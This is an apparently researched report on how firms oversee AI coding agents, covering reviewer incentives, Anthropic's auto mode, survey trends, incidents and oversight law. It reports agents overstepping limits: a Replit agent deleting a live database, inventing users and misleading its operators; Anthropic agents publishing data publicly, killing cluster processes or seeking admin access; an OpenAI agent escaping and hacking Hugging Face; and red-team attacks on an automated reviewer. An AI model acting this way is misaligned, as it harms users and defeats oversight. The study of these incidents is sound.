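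Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics in a follow-up first released in March 2026. The AI's output is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches an existing error with probability q(e), and the effort costs the reviewer c(e). The final output is then correct with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). The firm can't see how hard the reviewer looked, so it pays a bonus w for each correct output. The reviewer expects to gain

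w × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e)

The reviewer adds effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns. Writing c′(e) for the cost of slightly more effort and q′(e) for the extra chance of catching an error, that point is where w × p × q′(e) = c′(e). The bonus the firm needs is therefore

w = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

If c′ / q′ is $1, the bonus is $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1%, and $1,000 at 0.1%. It grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. At 0.1%, the firm would also pay the $1,000 for almost every output, because at least 99.9% of them are correct whether or not anyone checks them.

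Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on how accurate the output is, a more sophisticated bonus may slow the growth in cost, but the minimum cost still grows without limit as the error rate p falls. For reviewers who care only about their average pay, the minimum across all such bonuses rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus rises a hundredfold. Checking a random sample of the work or comparing reviewers with one another doesn't avoid the problem, because both methods still reward accuracy that comes mostly from the AI.

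The result depends on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive as the bonus, and at an error rate of 0.1% the reviewer would lose less than $1 per output on average. Few employees would accept such fines, but the risk of losing a job or a professional license may have much the same effect. The paradox is therefore probably most serious for low-paid reviewers with little to lose, and less serious for an engineer whose own project the agent could destroy.

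Bastani and Cachon expect firms to delay or limit their use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The first response would preserve limits on agents, but only because the firm can't afford to supervise them. The second would remove human approval. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon warns that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

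### Planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors deliberately. The firm makes the AI's answer wrong in a small, random share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one. If the share is ρ and the bonus is b, a reviewer who cares only about average pay chooses the effort at which

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If c′ / q′ is again $1 and the firm plants an error in 2% of tasks, it must offer a bonus of $50. The firm pays the bonus only when the reviewer catches a planted error, so bonuses average at most $1 per task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

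Planting errors to test reviewers works only if they can't tell which errors are planted. The safest source is the AI's own past mistakes, because they look real. Altering correct answers gives the firm an endless supply, but reviewers may learn to spot the alterations and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues think this risk matters less when mistakes are hard to find but easy to fix, as in proofreading. Their experiments simulated reviewers labeling data, so they don't show how engineers would react to fake requests from an agent.

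Anthropic's test in effect planted an error without offering the bonus, which shows that planted errors can measure attention to permission prompts. A firm could run the same test on its own staff to measure its catch rate, the one number in the approval rule that most firms have to guess. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, and suggest that staff who miss one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

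Planted errors can keep reviewers alert, but the review may still cost more than it saves. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and causes a $500 loss, even a perfect reviewer prevents an average of only 25 cents of loss per action reviewed, which may not cover the bonuses. If the harmful action would cause a $1 million loss, the reviewer prevents up to $500 per action. The method therefore makes sense for a small number of dangerous actions but not for routine commands.

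Firms can also pay less for careful review by telling reviewers which tasks the AI is likely to get wrong. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and nearly all its errors fall in 1% of its tasks, the error rate in those tasks is about 10%. When the reviewer knows which tasks those are, the simple bonus needed to keep the reviewer checking them drops from $1,000 to $10.

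Even attentive, well-paid reviewers may miss harmful actions. The same Wharton article describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. On average, the radiologists performed about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. They considered the AI's opinion but gave it too little weight, and they forgot that it came from the same images they were looking at. Someone who judges an agent's request from the agent's own summary has a similar problem, because the summary and the request contain the same mistakes.

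### Plans, interruptions and audits

People who favor lighter oversight can accept nearly all of this and reply that people should never have been asked to approve single commands. A person could instead judge the plan at the start, interrupt when the work goes wrong, and audit the result. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports the first part of that reply. So does the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%), both points where a person has something to contribute.

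But a good plan can still lead to a harmful action. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public website. In another, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of chips' worth of training work. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Nobody would have approved a plan that included these steps, but at least the first arose only after something failed along the way, so a person reviewing the plan could not have caught it.

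A user could try to write a plan or prompt that covers every such case. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists argued about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. The agent made its own assumptions when the instructions said too little, but writing overly detailed instructions meant the scientists did a good part of the work themselves. Firms face the same choice whenever they move supervision to the start of a task.

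Yan also tested standing rules, which one group of participants set before the simulated day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules had made them feel safer. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including time writing the rules.

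The "never" rules did work, since they blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to pay attention. Moving decisions earlier therefore helps when people commit to an answer, which few participants did. (Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group to even out the numbers, so the comparison wasn't fully random.)

Interrupting an agent takes more attention than reviewing its plan, because someone has to watch it work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. This fits the finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, mainly to steer the work. Interruption works well for stopping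 an agent that is wasting time, but poorly for stopping a deletion that takes half a second, and it can't work at all for an agent that runs unattended overnight.

Audits don't have to be fast, but they take time and need records. Only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did, which is consistent with the gaps the company surveys found. Reading the records can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at a normal speed.

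Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss a serious fault. In one test task in the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to work out an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly's data to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the numbers fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with no sign of the error.

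The laboratory also had a quicker way to check. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and a glance shows whether the analysis is badly wrong. Passi and Singh recommend that builders look for such cues instead of showing people everything. The plot can still miss errors, however. One common programming language counts video frames from zero and another counts from one, and an agent that mixes them up attaches every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks right. The researcher knew to look for that mistake from long experience with the data. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of knowledge if agents do all the analysis.

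## Whether firms are loosening or tightening the limits

If routine approvals do more harm than good, we would expect firms to drop them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's coding agent now works by default without asking a person to approve each action, and in one large survey, far fewer IT leaders required human review of high-risk actions than six months earlier. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that the share of firms expecting to keep human approval doubled between July and August.

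### From experiment to default

Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, went from an experiment to the default setting in about eight months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to switch on. In June, people on Team and Enterprise plans still couldn't use it until an administrator enabled it. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its other Claude apps.

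The change took longer to reach large organizations. In August, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers within about a month, after notifying their administrators. But on September 23, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers still started with manual approval. By November 24, Anthropic listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and provider for users with a recent enough version, except at organizations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Sessions there start in manual mode, though users can switch.

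Administrators can choose another starting mode for the whole organization or remove auto mode altogether. How many did so is unknown, because Anthropic's announcement describes customers that welcomed the change and would be unlikely to include one that had turned auto mode off. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on handwritten lists of permitted commands. At Gusto, the reviewer has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

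### How a default decides for a firm

Claude Code starts in the mode the user requested at launch. If the user didn't request one, it uses the mode in a settings file, or the built-in default if no mode is set there. An organization's settings override a user's own. Firms that wrote manual approval into their settings therefore still have it, but firms that wanted manual approval and relied on the old default get auto mode with a software update.

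Suppose 1,000 firms use the product: 100 have set manual approval, 50 have set auto mode, and 850 have set nothing. Before the update, 5% of the firms start in auto mode. Afterwards, 90% do, because the 850 that set nothing now start in it too, even though no firm has changed its setting. A researcher would see a large loosening in the usage logs but find no change by asking managers whether they had changed their approval policy.

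Users see a notice the first time a session starts in the new mode, and Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email. So a firm has a chance to object, but somebody has to read the message and act on it. If nobody does, the firm loses the human approval it used to keep by default.

A firm may also lose pauses it never thought of as limits. Anthropic says auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Before auto mode, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, so a firm that relied on those questions may now get fewer of them.

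In other respects the new default is stricter. Claude Code sets aside any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run any command, so those commands also go to the reviewer. The reviewer also blocks uploads to a company's own code and storage services until someone lists those services as trusted. A firm can still require a person to approve chosen actions, such as submitting code changes, even in auto mode. Auto mode adds a check for employees who had stopped reading approval prompts or had switched them off.

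Anthropic has tightened at least one default. For a time, some unattended runs, in which another program starts the agent and nobody is watching, could begin in auto mode. In a later version they start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the firm has set up a way to approve it. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, which returns new sessions to manual approval. A vendor can therefore tighten or loosen a firm's limits without asking the firm.

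The vendor also sets the price of automated review. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the reviewer's extra computing, and planned to do the same elsewhere. This brings the customer's cost of an automated review, c in the rule for approval gates, close to zero, while a human review costs as much as before.

### Standing rules

Users were removing permission prompts well before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and the share had been rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

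At that pace, the share with a standing rule would have been between 55% and 60% when auto mode became the default in mid-August. But this measure exaggerates the trend. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so a user who wrote one in February still counts in June, and the share can keep rising even if users aren't writing rules any faster. Experienced users also approve less by hand, so some of the growth may come from the same people getting used to the product.

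A better measure would be the share of commands that ran each week without a person's approval, grouped by how much harm they could do. A rule that lets an agent run tests without approval is a much larger concession on a machine connected to a live payment system than in a sandbox.

### What VentureBeat found

VentureBeat surveyed people at companies with at least 100 employees about whether agents may change live software with only automated tests as a check. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* and Machine Learning Times report results for June, and Renascence reports some for July. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) compares July with August.

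| | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow some changes without human review, or are building systems to do so within a year | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | – | 20% | 42% |
| Fully trust automated tests | 5% | 13% | – |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail customers | about 50% | 49% | 61% |

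The July and August figures for allowing changes and keeping approval cover only organizations that deploy autonomous agents. The June figure may cover all respondents. The 61% figure covers only organizations that test agents before release.

The rise from 20% to 42% is too large to be explained by small samples alone. About 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents. If about 90 of the July respondents did, and both groups were random samples, the true rise would probably be between 10 and 34 points. But the samples weren't random, because the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. Each month's group was also separate, so the survey didn't follow the same firms over time.

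The August group also contained more people with the final say over buying AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. That should have raised the overall share allowing unreviewed changes, or building toward them, because these decision-makers were the more permissive group in July. With August's mix of respondents, July's 75% would have been about 77%. Plumb points out that the share fell among decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%.

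The two groups probably differed in other ways, though. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Business software rarely gains users that fast, so VentureBeat may have reached a different set of companies in August. That would also help explain the 12-point jump in the share reporting a customer-facing failure. The August question covered the previous 12 months, and if the July one did too, the two periods overlapped almost entirely.

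Even if the drop from 75% to 56% is real, firms may not have restored any approvals they had removed. The 56% combines 32% that already let certain low-risk agents or changes through without review and 24% that were working toward it. If the 32% was the same in July, the whole drop came from firms shelving their plans. The share expecting human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most hardly changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

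VentureBeat's latest figure for human approval appears to be from August. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a related problem that VentureBeat's October survey covered. In the previous 12 months, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a live AI system. Of those, 45%, or about a fifth of all respondents, either saw performance drop and had to rework the software around the model, or went back to the old one. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that a new model sometimes just acts differently.

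Firms that change models often could regularly restore limits they had loosened. Suppose a firm stops requiring approval for server restarts after watching an agent handle 500 of them well. Its evidence covers only that model in that software, so it has good reason to require approval again for a while when it replaces the model. VentureBeat didn't ask whether firms do this.

### The opposite result

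JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows* (July 2026), a survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain, found that firms were rapidly loosening limits. The share of leaders whose organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, and the share whose organizations allowed full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action.

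JumpCloud announced in the headline of its press release, *New Study* (2026), that most organizations had abandoned human oversight of AI. That is true only if automated review after the fact counts as abandonment. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling what agents can access, so it benefits if customers worry about uncontrolled agents. All survey respondents came from organizations with 200 to 2,500 employees that mainly use Google's office software, and JumpCloud describes its trends as directional because the questions and the sample changed between surveys.

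Some of the fall could have come from firms moving from testing agents to using them in critical roles, without any firm changing its rules. Channel Insider's *JumpCloud Report Finds AI Agent Security Gaps Widening* covered an earlier JumpCloud report, in which 48% of firms still testing agents required a person's approval for high-risk actions, compared with 29% of firms with agents in critical roles. But even if every firm had moved from testing to critical use, the share would have fallen only to 29%, not to 25%. So unless the new wording explains the rest, some firms loosened their rules.

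JumpCloud and VentureBeat could both be right, because JumpCloud compared late 2025 with mid-2026 and the decline VentureBeat reported came afterwards. Firms may have loosened approval requirements through the first half of the year and become more cautious over the summer. This would also fit Illumio's finding that most firms had let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier.

Differences in wording may matter more than any of these trends, because "requires human approval" can mean approval for one kind of action or for all of them. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) carries an October announcement from Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. In its survey, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77% required human approval. That 77% is 52 points higher than JumpCloud's 25%. JumpCloud's own figure fell by only 15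 points in six months, and the share expecting to keep human approval in VentureBeat's surveys rose by 22 points in a month.

The use of agents is also growing, which can increase the number of actions agents take without approval even if no firm relaxes its rules. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, though most organizations still limited the agents' autonomy. If a firm lets each agent take ten actions a day without approval, going from five agents to 50 would raise the total from 50 such actions a day to 500.

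### What incidents changed

Firms often add approvals after a failure, as DORA observed of software teams. In the best-known agent failure, in July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also made up thousands of users and gave misleading explanations. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had instead begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

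When a firm separates test data from customers' records, an agent working on the test data can still delete it by mistake, but the customers' records are safe. The separation doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's actions, so firms have little reason to remove it later. An approval rule delays every action and gets harder to justify with each month without an accident, so the separation should outlast approvals that firms add after a scare.

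The incident also affected companies that had nothing to do with Replit. In an article published by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, a practitioner recalls that "Replit" became shorthand for a group of requirements: agents should start in a sandbox, get only the access they need, and require explicit approval only for destructive operations, and the records should let people reconstruct what happened. This is one person's recollection, and it is better evidence of what engineers talked about than of what their companies did.

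A year later, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, a Business Standard article that mentioned the incident reported that companies were restricting what agents can do and reach, and deciding when people should step in. In the same article, Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering firm QBurst, said he thinks most companies should use cheaper and less capable models for now. Others wanted a "kill switch", though Sharda Tickoo of TrendAI considers it a last line of defense.

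VentureBeat's August figures rose just after the OpenAI incident, but Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why firms became more cautious. The August respondents were also much more likely than the July ones to use OpenAI's testing tools, so there is no sign that the incident put this group off the company. The HFS survey that Business Standard cites as evidence of restriction dates from early in the year, so its results can't be a response to events in July.

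Anthropic has also had near misses, including an agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public website. It still uses auto mode by default for all its own work with Claude Code. It has made the automated reviewer stricter about particular dangers rather than bringing back human approval. The reviewer now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and looks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Anthropic also designed it never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organization, which leaves that decision to a person. Anthropic doesn't link these rules to its near misses, but they address similar mistakes.

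Anthropic also strengthened the reviewer after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks and shared some of those that got through. The reviewer then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Still, the results show that a company can respond to failures by improving an automated check, without taking up more of users' time.

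In VentureBeat's July survey of 108 respondents, 49% had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal tests and then caused a problem for customers, and 24% had done so more than once. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, those firms were the most likely to be taking people out of deployment decisions.

Firms that use agents heavily will have more failures and also more to gain from dropping review, so this result doesn't show that failures make firms careless. If 1% of releases fail, a firm that makes ten releases a year has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, while a firm that makes 1,000 is almost certain to have one. The busier firm also saves far more time by automating its approvals. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single bad failure usually makes a firm bring back human review. But trust in automated tests rose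 mainly among firms that hadn't yet had such a failure.

### Approvals are falling faster than replacements arrive

JumpCloud's figures and the growth of standing rules fit the view that firms are steadily loosening the limits, but VentureBeat's August results do not. Those results fit a pattern of loosening with reversals only if firms act on what they told VentureBeat. What Replit and Anthropic did fits a shift from approving actions to limiting damage, and there are some signs of this shift in what firms buy. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a separate VentureBeat survey of 107 companies in August. The biggest areas of spending on software for running agents were monitoring and debugging (31%) and enforcing security and permissions (30%). Tools for building workflows, which had ranked first a month earlier, were at 19%.

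But many firms have done little to replace the approvals with other controls. JumpCloud found that organizations had adopted an average of 3.1 out of ten recommended practices for governing AI. Only 37% controlled access by role, and 21% had controls for the accounts that software uses. The share that had fully connected agents to their systems for managing identity and access rose by eight points in six months, while the share requiring human review before high-risk actions fell by 15 points. In the earlier JumpCloud report, 55% had no central way to shut down an agent that went wrong. In VentureBeat's August spending survey, 21% of companies could detect an agent's overspending only afterwards, from records.

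The most likely reading is that people are approving fewer routine actions, and that limits on damage are replacing those approvals sooner in vendors' products than in the firms that use them. The reversals so far are mostly in firms' stated plans. This is a judgment from surveys that contradict one another and from a handful of companies, and better data could overturn it. Each pattern should leave different traces:

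| Pattern | Human approval of the same kind of action | What agents can reach | After a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loosening | Falls and stays low | Widens | Little changes |
| Loosening with reversals | Falls, then rises after failures or model changes | Widens, then narrows | Approvals return, at least for a time |
| Shift to limiting damage | Falls | Narrows, or widens only where people can undo the result | Firms add barriers, backups or automatic cut-outs |

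To tell whether firms are loosening or tightening the limits, researchers would have to check the same firms every few months and record, for each kind of action, how often a person approved it beforehand and whether the agent could have done lasting harm. They would also need to know whether each firm chose its settings or inherited them. Following each firm for at least a year after a failure would show whether it still requires any newly added approvals once people have stopped talking about the failure.

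Vendors already hold much of this information. Anthropic, for example, could publish the shares of Enterprise customers that kept manual approval when auto mode became the default, switched back later, or never changed the setting. If many customers switched back and stayed with manual approval, that would be the clearest sign yet that firms value human approval enough to keep spending time on it.

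## Whether law, liability and insurance hold the limits in place

A firm that no longer gains from a limit may have to keep it if a law or an insurer requires it. A requirement that a person approve each action would keep approval gates in place however good agents became. Firms could drop the gates if they were only required to keep records, be able to intervene or name a responsible person.

### What the EU AI Act requires

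The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated official text, a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

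Article 14 requires people to approve a system's actions one at a time only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to police or border work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

An employer could therefore let an agent sort job applications and still satisfy Article 14, as long as a competent person was monitoring it and could step in. The GDPR, an older EU law on data protection, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Since 2018, it has generally given people the right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a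 decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, a firm whose staff approve nearly everything an agent proposes might not be able to present their approval as a human decision.

Companies that use high-risk systems have duties too. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the adopted text, notes that Article 26(2) makes them responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires them to keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Many firms may find it harder to provide these records than a stop button, since only about half of the organizations in Illumio's survey could see and audit every action their agents took.

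Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. A firm that lets an agent do more without asking may therefore owe more oversight, though it can argue that a more reliable agent poses less risk.

The Act leaves the form of oversight fairly open. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, a system designer might retrain the AI after noticing over many cases that it was getting worse, and a compliance officer might order retraining on the basis of patient reports. Because Article 14 requires that someone be able to interrupt the system, a hospital would probably still need the first layer, but it could put most of its effort into the other two. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight makes people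 responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment has been in force since July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

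A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For agents, a lot could depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. Nearly half of the companies in VentureBeat's October survey had replaced the model in a live system within a year.

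The Act's bigger limitation is its scope. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Agents that write code, issue refunds or restart ordinary servers would mostly fall outside the list, so firms will still make most decisions about approval gates even after 2027.

### Named managers in British and Australian finance

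Some financial regulators require a named person to answer for each part of a business. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, told Zorz that finance is the furthest ahead on this, because Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect someone to be accountable for what AI does. The regimes are general, though, and apply to AI because they cover whatever a firm does.

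The British regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other regulated financial firms since December 2019. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms there generally must hold back at least 40% of an accountable executive's variable pay for four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties under the regime.

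Neither regime requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but both could encourage it. When only 0.1% of actions are harmful, the firm in the earlier example would save $4.60 per action by dropping its $5 review. The responsible manager would see little of that money and might prefer to keep the approvals as evidence of reasonable steps. Holding a named manager accountable could therefore keep some approval steps in place after they stop saving the firm money. But the approvals might become a formality, because reviewers often approve without looking. If regulators asked what share of harmful actions reviewers catch, a manager would find it much harder to defend a review that catches few of them.

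### Advice and promises

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends more human approval than the AI Act requires. It advises firms to require a person's consent before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact.

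The agencies also recommend that an agent have no write access to its logs, and that a person review any request to delete them before it goes ahead. They concede that complete logs can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them. Their other recommendations are to give agents only the access they need, to assign responsibility for errors clearly, and to increase autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

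The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many firms already ignore this advice. The agencies present some of their advice as temporary, telling firms to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August after an agent behaved in an unintended way.

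The guidance isn't legally binding, and it includes a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. It could still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care can consider what security agencies recommended at the time.

The White House's agreement with AI companies is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

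The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The agreed dates don't include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

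Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made these promises. A bank that uses their agents has made no such promise, but the audits could still affect it because many firms never change a vendor's default settings. If an auditor persuaded one vendor to tighten its defaults, the limits could change at thousands of firms.

| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it covers | Binding? | From |
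|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system; trained overseers; logs | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK senior managers regime | A named responsible manager | Banks and most other regulated financial firms | Yes | 2016 or 2019 |
| Australian Financial Accountability Regime | A named responsible executive | Banks, insurers and pension funds | Yes | 2024 or 2025 |
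| Guidance from CISA and allied agencies | Approval of high-impact actions; least privilege; logs; assigned responsibility | Any organization that builds or uses agents | No | May 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audit and board oversight | Six AI companies | No | December 2026 and January 2027 |

Only one rule in the table asks for a person to approve high-impact actions in general, and it is voluntary.

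### What liability adds to the break-even rule

Liability works differently, because it changes what a firm gains from a limit without requiring any particular one. Let L now be the whole loss from a harmful action, including other people's, and let r be the share of it that the firm ends up paying. A gate pays for the firm when

q × p × r × L > c

If review catches 80% of harmful actions (q), each uncaught one loses $500 (L) and each review costs $5 (c), a firm that bears half the loss drops the gate once fewer than 2.5% of actions are harmful. If the law makes the firm pay for the whole loss, it keeps the gate until that rate falls below 1.25%. In practice, many people never claim. If outsiders recover only a tenth of their losses, the firm's share of the loss (r) is 0.55 and it drops the gate at about 2.3%, close to the 2.5% threshold without liability.

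Full liability therefore keeps a gate in place for longer, but only while the gate saves more than it costs society as a whole. Below 1.25%, a firm that pays for all the damage is still better off without the gate. Fines or punitive damages could raise r above 1 and keep the gate in place even longer.

American negligence law has nearly the same rule. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. A firm that drops approvals once agents are reliable enough could defend itself with that reasoning. Liability also doesn't give firms a reason to prefer human reviewers. If people stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a firm that pays for its failures has good reason to spend the money on an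 automated reviewer or tested backups instead.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how US law might make firms pay for harm their AI agents cause. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. An employer can also be liable for carelessly choosing someone (negligent selection) or carelessly supervising them (negligent supervision). If courts applied these doctrines to software, a firm that gave an agent a job it was unfit for might be liable for negligent selection, and a firm that never checked on its agent might be liable for negligent supervision.

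Vicarious liability could discourage firms from controlling their AI agents. Courts usually hold a firm vicariously liable for employees but not for independent contractors, and they tell the two apart partly by how much control the firm exercises. A firm might therefore argue that it shouldn't pay because it had left an agent alone. Liability for negligent supervision, by contrast, encourages control, because a firm that left the agent alone would have to explain why that was reasonable. Gabison and Xian rely partly on hypothetical cases, and note that other scholars would treat an AI's failures as product defects and make its provider pay.

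The EU is moving some liability to providers. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the maker was careless. If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. That gives makers a reason to keep good records, which fits Kolt's argument that the law of AI agents needs to support visibility as well as liability.

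### What courts have decided

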